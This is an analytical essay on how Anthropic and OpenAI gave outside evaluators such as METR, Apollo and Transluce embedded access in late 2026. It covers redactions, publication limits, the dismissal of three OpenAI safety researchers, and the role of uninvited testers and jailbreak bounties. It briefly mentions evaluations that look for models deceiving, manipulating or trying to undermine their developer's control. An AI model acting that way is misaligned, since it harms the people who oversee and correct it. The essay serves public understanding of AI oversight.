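In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise, but the two companies' arrangements were quite different.

Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to get this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company gave the six employees equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require some redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says that Anthropic admitted approving new evaluators' reports.

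Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report shows how much a company can remove even without a veto. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

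METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything was left out, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This matters because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff were unsure how to put it together.

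Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could take back any authority METR had over the company. METR had disclosed that some of its people had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He was also right about the comparison with banks, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

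### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has an agreed scope and writes its own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
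|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date in the September promise | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited access to training, tests and internal use of models | A handful of models and selected internal tests and records |
| Limits on publishing | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | Redactions, and nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| May describe those limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

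Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will, from early December, check how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They will be able to read the models' raw reasoning, which is the text a model writes before it answers. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends. It also decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's decisions.

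Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Its staff can test at least one model that OpenAI hasn't released, but under the agreement they can't publish the results. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public won't learn about them from this assessment. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive an unredacted report, which it can at least compare with the public version.

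Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement.

Some researchers thought OpenAI had broken its word. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

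In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but agreed that the programme didn't meet Altman's promise. Both points seem fair. In 2024, an outsider would have had little hope of reading OpenAI's internal safety tests.

### Three dismissals

Evaluators also need employees at AI companies to feel free to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to SecurityWeek.

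The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute OpenAI's version and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

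An outsider can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. OpenAI does have secrets it should protect from careless employees, including some that would help attackers. But even if it was right to fire the three, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything a manager hasn't approved.

The rules for the new assessors may add to that caution. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches someone from Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but this only helps an assessor who knows whom to ask, not an employee who wants to raise a concern in confidence. The safe harbours for AI research would not help that employee either, because they protect people who test a company's products, not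 employees who share its internal information.

### Invited and uninvited testers

Longpre and Appel use "third-party" only for researchers who have no contract with the developer, and call contracted testers "second-party". By their definition, METR and the other embedded evaluators are closer to contractors than to the uninvited researchers who send in flaw reports. Embedded evaluators can see training records and unreleased models that uninvited researchers can't. Uninvited researchers choose their own subjects and can publish without the company editing their work, but they may lose their accounts.

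Software companies have found that they need both hired testers and bounties. Facebook's first bounty, for example, turned up flaws that its hired testers had missed. Claude Fable 5 is a less clear example from AI. 0DIN announced jailbreaks after invited testers had failed, but those jailbreaks may not have been universal, though Anthropic would want to know about them either way.

Invited evaluators can't completely replace uninvited ones, because the company decides whether to invite them. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public oversight. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits, also recommend safe harbours for good-faith research.

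Invited evaluators could still crowd out uninvited ones. A developer that has six examiners in its offices might see less reason to promise uninvited researchers that it won't close their accounts, and a government might accept the examiners' report as proof that outsiders have checked everything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Apollo and METR concentrate on models that might escape control or speed up AI research, so other evaluators will probably have to test whether, for example, a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in Swahili.

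The two groups could also help each other. After an outsider reports a jailbreak, an embedded evaluator with access to the safeguards could check whether the developer has done more than block the exact wording in the report, and tell the outsider.
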